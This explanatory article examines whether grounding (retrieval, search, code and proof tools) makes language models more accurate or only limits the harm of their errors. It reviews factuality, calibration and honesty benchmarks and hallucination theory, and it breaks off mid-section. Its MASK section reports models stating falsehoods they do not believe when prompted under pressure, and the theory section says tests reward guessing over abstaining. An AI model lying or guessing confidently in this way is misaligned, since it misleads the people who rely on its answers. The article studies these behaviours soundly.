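# Does external grounding make language models more accurate, or only limit the harm of their errors?

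## What grounding is, and the two things it could do

Large language models are programs that continue text, and many people now ask them questions as they would a search engine. Some of the answers are false, and false answers often read as fluently as true ones. A common remedy is grounding, which gives the model access to information or checks outside its parameters (the numbers set during training) while it answers. These may come from a company's files, the web, a program that runs code, or a proof checker, which tests whether a formal proof is valid.

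Google Cloud, which sells grounding as a service, defines it as the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information. In its documentation, the company promises fewer hallucinations (statements that are not factual), which would make the model right more often. It also promises "auditability", meaning links to the sources, which would only help people find out when the model is wrong. A product can deliver either benefit without the other.

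### How a model answers without help

A model without tools splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on them, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It never looks anything up. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state in this way, from its trained weights alone.

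Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarize the usual account of how a model retrieves a fact from its weights. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early layers gather the pieces of the name into its last token. Later layers add facts about Merkel to that token, and at the end of the prompt the model extracts the one that fits, "German". Hochman and colleagues then overwrote the internal activity of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, layer by layer to find the smallest set of layers that still gave the right answer. For most facts, that set contained several layers with gaps between them, and a different set could also produce the answer. So unlike a row in a database, a fact in such a model has no single location, and it carries no date or source that a reader could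 inspect.

The weights also determine whether the model answers at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now well out of date, and found a circuit that by default makes it reply that it has insufficient information. A signal for familiar names suppresses this circuit, so the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the weights hold nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so made-up answers may well have other causes too.

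### What changes with documents, searches and tools

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts a collection of documents into passages in advance and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and places them in the model's input beside the question. The model still produces its answer token by token with the same weights. The passages change the probability of each token, but nothing forces the answer to agree with them.

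Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They joined a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and reported that the system hallucinated less and had a memory that people could read and edit. For 82 political offices whose holders had changed, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with a 2018 index but only 4% with a 2016 index.

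Google Cloud recommends RAG as the usual way to ground a model. But Bousetouane (2026) warns in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that "retrieval is not automatically grounding", because the documents can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or planted by an attacker.

Many current systems let the model run the search. In the simplest arrangement OpenAI describes, software sends the user's question straight to a search tool and the model answers from the top results. According to OpenAI's documentation, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can instead choose whether to search. It can then issue a query, open a page, look for something within it, and refine its searches as it reads.

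This flexibility adds places where things can go wrong, which Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, sort by stage:

- The model writes a bad query, for instance one with the wrong year in it.
- The query is reasonable, but no page with the answer comes back.
- The right page comes back and the model misreads it.
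- The model could have read the right page correctly on its own, but other pages in the results lead it astray.

The links under an answer show only part of this. OpenAI notes that inline citations show only the most relevant references, and that the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer. A reader who clicks every link may therefore still miss the page that caused the mistake, though a developer can request the full list.

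Web search and RAG are evidence tools, which return information without a verdict on the answer. A verification tool runs or checks what the model has produced and can reject it. With a code interpreter, the model writes a short program, the interpreter executes it, and the result or an error message goes back into the model's input, where it can prompt a correction. A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) places the two kinds of tool at opposite ends of a spectrum: evidence tools return open-ended, noisy text, while verification tools such as interpreters, calculators, database queries and symbolic solvers return the same structured result each time. But a tool can run without error and still return a wrong answer, as when a database query fetches an outdated record or a program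 computes the wrong quantity. Verification tools catch the mistakes their checks cover, and for a question such as who won an election there may be nothing to execute.

### Accuracy and groundedness

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world, from groundedness, which is support in the source that the system supplies or cites, whether or not that source is right. In its example, a passage names the former holder of an office, and the user asks who holds it today. A model that copies the old name gives a grounded but false answer, while one that gives the new name from its weights is accurate but unsupported by the passage. The old name would have been correct if the user had asked who held the office according to the document.

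Assistants make errors of this kind in ordinary use. *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (RTHK, 2025) reports that when European broadcasters tested assistants in 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" to "Who is the Pope?" after Leo XIV had succeeded him. The German broadcaster DW found Olaf Scholz still named as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. The wrong name alone does not reveal the cause. The assistant may have copied an old page, or it may have had a current page and still answered from its outdated weights. Better retrieval would help only in the first case.

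An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union study from which these cases come, rated sourcing and accuracy separately. It found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

Making an answer more grounded can make it less accurate. In Huang's example, a passage contains a wrong date, and a technique that makes the model rely more on its context makes the answer more faithful to the passage but more likely to be false. Groundedness leads to accuracy only to the extent that the sources are correct and suit the question.

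The word "hallucination" blurs this difference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts how its meaning has widened from text that the input does not support to include text that is false about the world. A vendor's claim that grounding "reduces hallucinations" could refer to either, and evidence that grounding reduces one kind does not show that it reduces the other.

### From wrong answers to harm

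A question put to a model has three possible outcomes. The answer is right, the answer is wrong, or the model abstains, which means that it declines or says that it does not know. Only wrong answers mislead anyone, and only when nobody stops them first. That gives a simple identity for the expected harm of a question:

**expected harm = P(wrong answer) × P(not caught, given wrong) × cost of an uncaught error**

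The cost is the average damage a false statement does once someone believes it or acts on it. The identity treats caught errors and abstentions as harmless. In practice both take time, and an unhelpful refusal can do harm, but the simplification keeps the main quantities separate. Grounding makes models more accurate if it lowers the first factor, and limits harm if it lowers the second or third.

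An invented example shows how far these two effects can diverge. A model without tools gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Its readers are wary and catch half of the errors, so 20 go uncaught. With web search, the same model gets only 15 wrong, but the links reassure its readers, who catch just a fifth of the errors, so 12 go uncaught. If the developer instead leaves the original answers unchanged and adds links that readers check, the model still gets 40 wrong, but readers catch 80% of the errors and 8 go uncaught.

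| Invented case, 100 answers | Wrong | Share caught | Uncaught | Change in errors | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding | 40 | 50% | 20 | – | – |
| Search, reassured readers | 15 | 20% | 12 | −62.5% | −40% |
| Links alone, readers who check | 40 | 80% | 8 | 0% | −60% |

The last column assumes that every uncaught error does the same harm. On these numbers, search makes the model far more accurate but prevents less harm than links that don't change its accuracy. A smaller gain in accuracy can even increase the harm. If search had cut the errors only from 40 to 30 and readers had caught a fifth of them, 24 would have slipped through, more than the 20 with no grounding. The third factor, the harm per uncaught error, could also rise if people rely on a searching assistant for weightier decisions. If it rises to more than about 1.67 times its previous level, the 12 remaining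 errors do more damage than the original 20.

Abstention complicates the first factor. Suppose the ungrounded model in the example had declined to answer 20 of the questions it got wrong. Its wrong answers would fall from 40 to 20, but it would give no more right answers. Huang therefore separates the share of questions a system answers, the error rate among those answers, and the error rate over all questions asked. Here the model would answer 80 questions, with an error rate of 25% among its answers and 20% over all questions. Both rates are below the original 40%, so evidence that grounding improves accuracy should include the number of right answers as well as wrong ones.

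### What the two camps expect

Some people expect grounding to make models more accurate because it supplies information missing from their weights. Training on older text can't supply the name of someone who took office last week, but a search can. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts, and search raised overall accuracy for all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 48.6% to 70.1%. The case is stronger for computation and formal proof, because a tool that rejects a bad result gives the model a chance to fix it before anyone sees it. The argument holds even if sources are sometimes wrong, as long as they are right more often than the model's unaided guesses.

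Those who expect grounding only to limit the harm of errors reply that it changes the input, but the same fallible model still has to read it. They can cite the same experiment. When Hu and colleagues traced the failures of the two best systems, they found that the main bottleneck came after retrieval. The models often had all the information they needed, but conflicting pages still misled them. On this view, the dependable benefit of grounding is that an answer comes with a link, which gives a reader, an editor or a piece of software a place to start checking that an answer from the model's weights alone does not.

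Containment also has a weakness, because it depends on somebody doing the checking. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. The assistants in the EBU's study did little to prompt doubt, since they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The two camps' claims are partly compatible, because one system can make fewer errors and also expose more of those that remain. They disagree about whether the drop in wrong answers is large and general or limited to questions with a clear, current source, and about whether links make readers more careful or less. Comparing the same model with and without search gives evidence on the first question, but settling the second requires studying what readers do with the links.

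## How truthfulness, groundedness and honesty are measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Several benchmarks whose names suggest they test truthfulness measure different things. They differ in whether they compare answers with the world or only with a document, and in whether they give the model a search tool or forbid one. They also score abstention differently, so a model that often says "I don't know" can rank high on one benchmark and low on another.

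### Short questions with one answer

The easiest answers to grade are single facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote each question to have one answer that would not change over time, and supplied a web page that supported it. A second trainer answered independently, and the team kept the question only if the two agreed. To keep the test hard, trainers read four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped any question that all four got right.

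Another language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two. Mistakes in the reference answers are more common. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% of them turned out to have a real fault, such as two reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Differences between models that score above about 97% would therefore mean little.

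To get one number, Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, the result is:

**F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)**

An abstention adds half as much to the score's denominator as a wrong answer does, so it lowers the score less. But a model still raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. Wei and colleagues note that subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

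In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found other faults in the question set. The set included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all its answers were dates. The researchers kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and resolved conflicts between sources. They also removed questions whose sources restrict AI companies' crawlers. The final set has 1,000 questions.

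The team also changed the grading. The original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, while the new one accepts any number within a stated range, such as 103 to 107 km for a 105 km cycle race. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one used to count as incorrect and now counts as not attempted. The same response can therefore be an error on one version and an abstention on the other, which affects comparisons of error rates across studies.

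Absolute scores also depend on how hard the designers make the test. Correcting and removing faulty questions raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then discarded questions that several leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. Because the remaining questions were selected for difficulty, the model's failure rate of almost half doesn't apply to the questions people ordinarily ask.

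A model can also get a higher F-score while making more false statements. In these 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.3% of the full set right, so it gave about 44 wrong answers per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 19.2% right, so it gave about 16 wrong answers per 100, but its F-score was 28.3, about half of Gemini's.

All of these results are for models without tools. Haas and colleagues restrict their test to parametric knowledge because models with tools score almost perfectly on the test. A high score also does not show that a model writes accurate long answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers correlates with accuracy on long ones.

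### Separating ignorance from guessing

AA-Omniscience also tests models without tools, but its scoring gives more weight to abstention. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the benchmark, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *AA-Omniscience*. Software generated the questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Each question follows an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

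Let *c*, *p* and *i* be the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and *a* the number of abstentions. Accuracy is *c* divided by the total. The other two measures are:

**index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)**

**hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)**

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that abstained on every question would also score zero. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

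Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with an index (now called the net score) of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 is also harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that models had largely mastered, corrected or replaced others, and cut the set from 6,000 to 3,000, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

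The hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 can be calculated from those two figures. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 79 right. Its index of 67 is the number right minus the number wrong, so it gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. The other 9 are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions the model didn't get right, which is 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

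So the most accurate model on the list has a hallucination rate above one half. This doesn't mean that more than half of its answers are false. The rate describes only the questions that the model failed to get right, and a model that knows more has fewer of these. They are also likely to be the hardest ones, where it may be difficult to tell a half-remembered fact from a known one. Comparing it with an invented, more cautious model shows what the rate leaves out:

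| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 30 | 12 | 58 | 18 | 17% | 29% |

Both models make 12 false statements. The cautious one has a much lower hallucination rate, but its answers are more than twice as likely to be false. Two settings of Google's Gemini 4 family have the lowest hallucination rates on the current page, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. As its name indicates, LFM3-1.7B has only about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a low rate doesn't show that a model has broad knowledge.

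A model update can also improve accuracy while worsening the hallucination rate. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives about 22.0 wrong answers per 100 questions for the older model and 23.8 for the newer one. The newer model therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and its index stayed the same.

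Companies could train models on the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes, but this does not seem to have inflated the scores so far. Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the average score on the public questions differed by only 0.2 points from that on the private ones. A bigger limitation is that users seldom tell an assistant to abstain when in doubt, as this test does, so the same model may guess more often in ordinary use.

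AA-Omniscience does not measure grounding either. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may work well with tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can search for the answer. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving the models a search engine.

### Long answers, claim by claim

Explanations and summaries can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to score such text. A model writes a biography, and software splits it into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, "Born in Vienna in 1901, she became a chemist" would yield a birthplace, a birth year and a profession. A person or a language model then checks each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports.

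A model can raise a score of this kind by saying little. Three safe sentences can get 100%, while a full and mostly correct biography gets less. The score also uses Wikipedia as the measure of truth, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts against the model.

Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their LongFact is a set of prompts on many subjects that call for long answers. Their grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), is a language model that uses Google Search. It works in these steps:

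1. It splits the response into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It sets aside claims that have nothing to do with the prompt.
4. It sends search queries about each remaining claim and judges from the results whether they support it.

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, which represents how many facts a reader wants, and is capped at 1. If *K* is 50, a response with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A response with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has a precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The ranking depends on *K*, since the short response would score higher if *K* were 10.

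A high score on such a test is less reliable when the model being tested can search too, because the model and its grader may retrieve the same mistaken web page, and the grader will then mark the error as correct. Counting claims also gives each the same weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. And a response can mislead by leaving out the claim that matters, even if every claim in it is true.

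### The four parts of FACTS

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, bring together tests of different sources of information. The suite comes from Google and has four parts:

- Parametric has 2,104 short questions, which models answer without tools. The topics reflect what many users ask about, and Wikipedia contains every answer.
- Search has 1,884 questions, most of them requiring several steps, and gives every model the same search engine.
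- Grounding supplies a document and asks for a long response based only on that document.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions on images. A response passes if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the reference facts or common knowledge.

Language models grade all four parts of the suite. The scores below date from December 2025, and newer models have since superseded those in the table. The last column subtracts the Parametric score from the Search score and is not part of the suite.

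| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Average | Search minus Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 | 42.6 |
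| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 29.3 |

The Parametric and Search scores come from different sets of questions. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept questions that five open models had all failed without search. For Search, they excluded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The last column therefore doesn't measure the benefit of search, and we can't conclude from it that search hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or more than doubled the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Opus.

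With the second filter, the designers removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without its search tool, so without the tool it would score close to zero on the questions that remain. With the tool it scored 60.0, a gain of near 60 points. The subtraction underestimates this gain at 29.3, about half the size. Neither number would hold for ordinary questions, because the designers chose questions that the model had failed without search.

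Some of the Search questions were also filtered in ways that may have put Google's own models at a disadvantage. The people who wrote one subset checked that a Gemini model of the time failed even with search, and the team discarded questions from another subset that Gemini could answer with search. This might partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak results. Measuring the effect of search requires giving the same model the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues mention one such comparison, on a subset of two-step questions they had not selected for difficulty. The Gemini models then available scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

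Grounding comes closest to the definition of groundedness in the previous section. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, such as a legal analysis or a medical study, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Because a vague response could pass this test easily, the judges also fail responses that do not properly address the request, such as one that answers a question about why revenue fell by saying that the company "faced challenges".

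The judges make a fair number of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses, of which people had already rated 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The other counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 flagged 46, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model, but would have flagged no ungrounded responses. The suite averages the two judges' scores, which helps if one is too lenient and the other too strict, but small differences between models on this part still deserve little weight.

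Even a perfect judge would measure only whether an answer agrees with the document, not whether the document is right. The o3 model had the third-highest Parametric score in the table and the lowest Grounding score, so knowing facts and keeping to a source are evidently separate abilities.

### Honesty as distinct from accuracy

None of these tests shows whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers have often presented accuracy as honesty, so that a model appears more honest merely because it knows more. Their benchmark tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt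 pushes it towards a different one.

The test has more than 1,500 examples. Each concerns a verifiable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. It might have to draft a press statement for a client whom the true figure would embarrass.
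2. In separate conversations, the model receives three neutral questions about the same proposition. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions follow. When the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the value stated in each response. Software then compares the statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the truth to score accuracy.

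These are separate comparisons, so all four combinations can occur, as in this invented case:

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 20% | 11.4% | No | No |

The third model misleads its reader unintentionally, which better information could fix, but the second model already has the right information. The model in the last row lies by the definition above, although its statement happens to be true.

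Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, none newer than early 2025. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of the examples, although its beliefs were accurate in 72.5%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate among the leading models, 26.6%, but this rose to 42.1% when the researchers repeated each pressure prompt ten times and checked whether any of the ten responses was a lie. These models are well out of date, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones, which were trained differently.

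Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. They also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. Part of this negative correlation arises because small models often have no consistent belief and so cannot lie under the definition used. When Ren and colleagues left those cases out, the correlation weakened, and on the stricter ten-run measure it vanished. The data are therefore good evidence that greater knowledge does not make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

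The main honesty score, 100% minus the share of lies, can mislead for the same reason. The very small Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, so it scored 86.9%, far better than any leading model. But it made an explicitly honest statement in only 13.9% of cases. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

In one of the six categories in MASK, the model's instructions contain the relevant facts but encourage it to tell the user something else. Looking up the facts would not help, because they are already in the input. Ren and colleagues found that no category accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so the models lied in this one too. Grounding a model in the facts therefore does not ensure that it reports them truthfully, at least when its instructions encourage it not to.

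Critics can object that a language model may have no stable beliefs for its statements to contradict. Its answer to a neutral question is also generated text, and might have been different if the question had been worded differently. On this view, MASK measures inconsistency rather than lying.

Ren and colleagues respond that repeated questioning screens out unstable answers, since they never count an inconsistent model as lying. They also found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which suggests that the answers reflect something lasting in the model. To check the labels further, they followed GPT-4o's responses with a prompt that removed the pressure and asked about the earlier statement. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie.

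These replies deal well with random variation but are less convincing about what the model represents as true when it writes the false statement. A pressure prompt can give the model a role to play, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying. The designers excluded obvious fiction, but they wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test whether the model had it. GPT-4o's later admissions could also come from rereading its earlier text and noticing that it was false. The safest interpretation is that MASK measures whether a model keeps to its own answers under pressure. A person who relies on the false statement suffers the same harm whether or not it counts as a lie.

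MASK's automatic scoring adds some error. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, its final verdicts matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. The lie rates also don't describe everyday use, because the prompts were chosen to elicit lies. A model with a high score may still deceive by omission, which MASK does not test.

### Calibration

An honest model that is unsure can still help its reader by stating how unsure it is. Calibration measures whether such statements are reliable. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 75% confidence, about three quarters of them are correct. Wei and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by asking models to state a percentage with each answer, and found that all of them overstated their confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a second measure of confidence. OpenAI's o1-preview,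 a 2024 model, was close to calibrated by this second measure. The spread of a model's answers may therefore indicate its uncertainty better than the percentage it states.

Researchers commonly summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For *N* answers in total and *n* answers in a bin:

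**expected calibration error = sum over bins of (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|**

The Brier score works on single answers instead. Confidence *p* is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

**Brier score = average of (p − y)²**

Lower is better for both expected calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A states 90% confidence for five answers and 60% for the other five, and gets three right in each bin. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so its expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.

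Model B states 60% for every answer. Model C states 90% for its six right answers and 10% for its four wrong ones.

| Invented model | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% or 60%, with three of five right each time | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B: always 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C: 90% when right, 10% when wrong | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Model B has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the four wrong answers. Model C is slightly miscalibrated, but a reader who ignored every answer with confidence below 50% would avoid all of its errors. The Brier score captures this difference because it depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as on how accurate its percentages are. The score can also improve just because a model gets more answers right, so a study of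 whether grounding makes a model's confidence more trustworthy has to report accuracy alongside calibration error and the Brier score.

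## What theory predicts

A model that answers from its weights will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this for pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They also argue that the errors survive later training because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

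### From writing statements to judging them

The proof links producing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |V| valid statements and |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

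**share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share mislabelled in the test − |V|/|E| − δ**

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes its examples. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. True statements below the threshold also lead to errors. If δ is small, the model gives everything below the threshold about as much total probability as the training source does. The true statements get very little of that probability, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

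A birthday that never appears in the training text has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information about it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. This is correct for the wrong dates but not for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the mislabelled share is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. For a birthday that the model has learned well, the mislabelled share is zero and the bound does not require any errors.

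### Facts that appear only once

To apply the bound to a whole class of facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of them the training text lacks, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times in total, and mentions 200 people's birthdays only once. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same source will be of people whose birthdays the text lacks. A pretrained model should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions drawn from that source.

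A model can memorize the facts that appeared once, so its errors don't have to fall on them. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. For other questions, the learner outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is very close to the lower bound, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

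In full, the result for one-off facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%:

**error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

*N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question no other example answers, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with *s* = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. The round figure of 20% is an approximation for very large amounts of text.

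The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training text has no errors, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but expect even more errors where it fails.
- The answers follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday does not help with another's.
- δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it so, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training can undo this.
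- The model has only its training text to go on.

Grounding removes the last assumption. The proof requires that, for a question missing from the training text, the model's output can't depend on the right answer. This no longer holds when the model has a search result that contains the answer. The more general bound still applies to a model with search, but it allows a much lower error rate, because a model that can look up a birthday can also tell the right date from the wrong ones.

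Even without search, the bound does not make false answers inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, describes a program that uses a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never errs, but its δ is large because it does not imitate the distribution of ordinary text. An earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), did not cover prompts or abstention.

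The theory fits some familiar errors better than others. Models rarely get the names of capital cities wrong, and training text repeats those names many times. But models are known for inventing references, even though books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages and in other works' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there may be a poor model rather than missing facts. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", however much text it is trained on.

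### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but common tests give it no reason to. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect this score if it answers:

**expected score = p − L(1 − p)**

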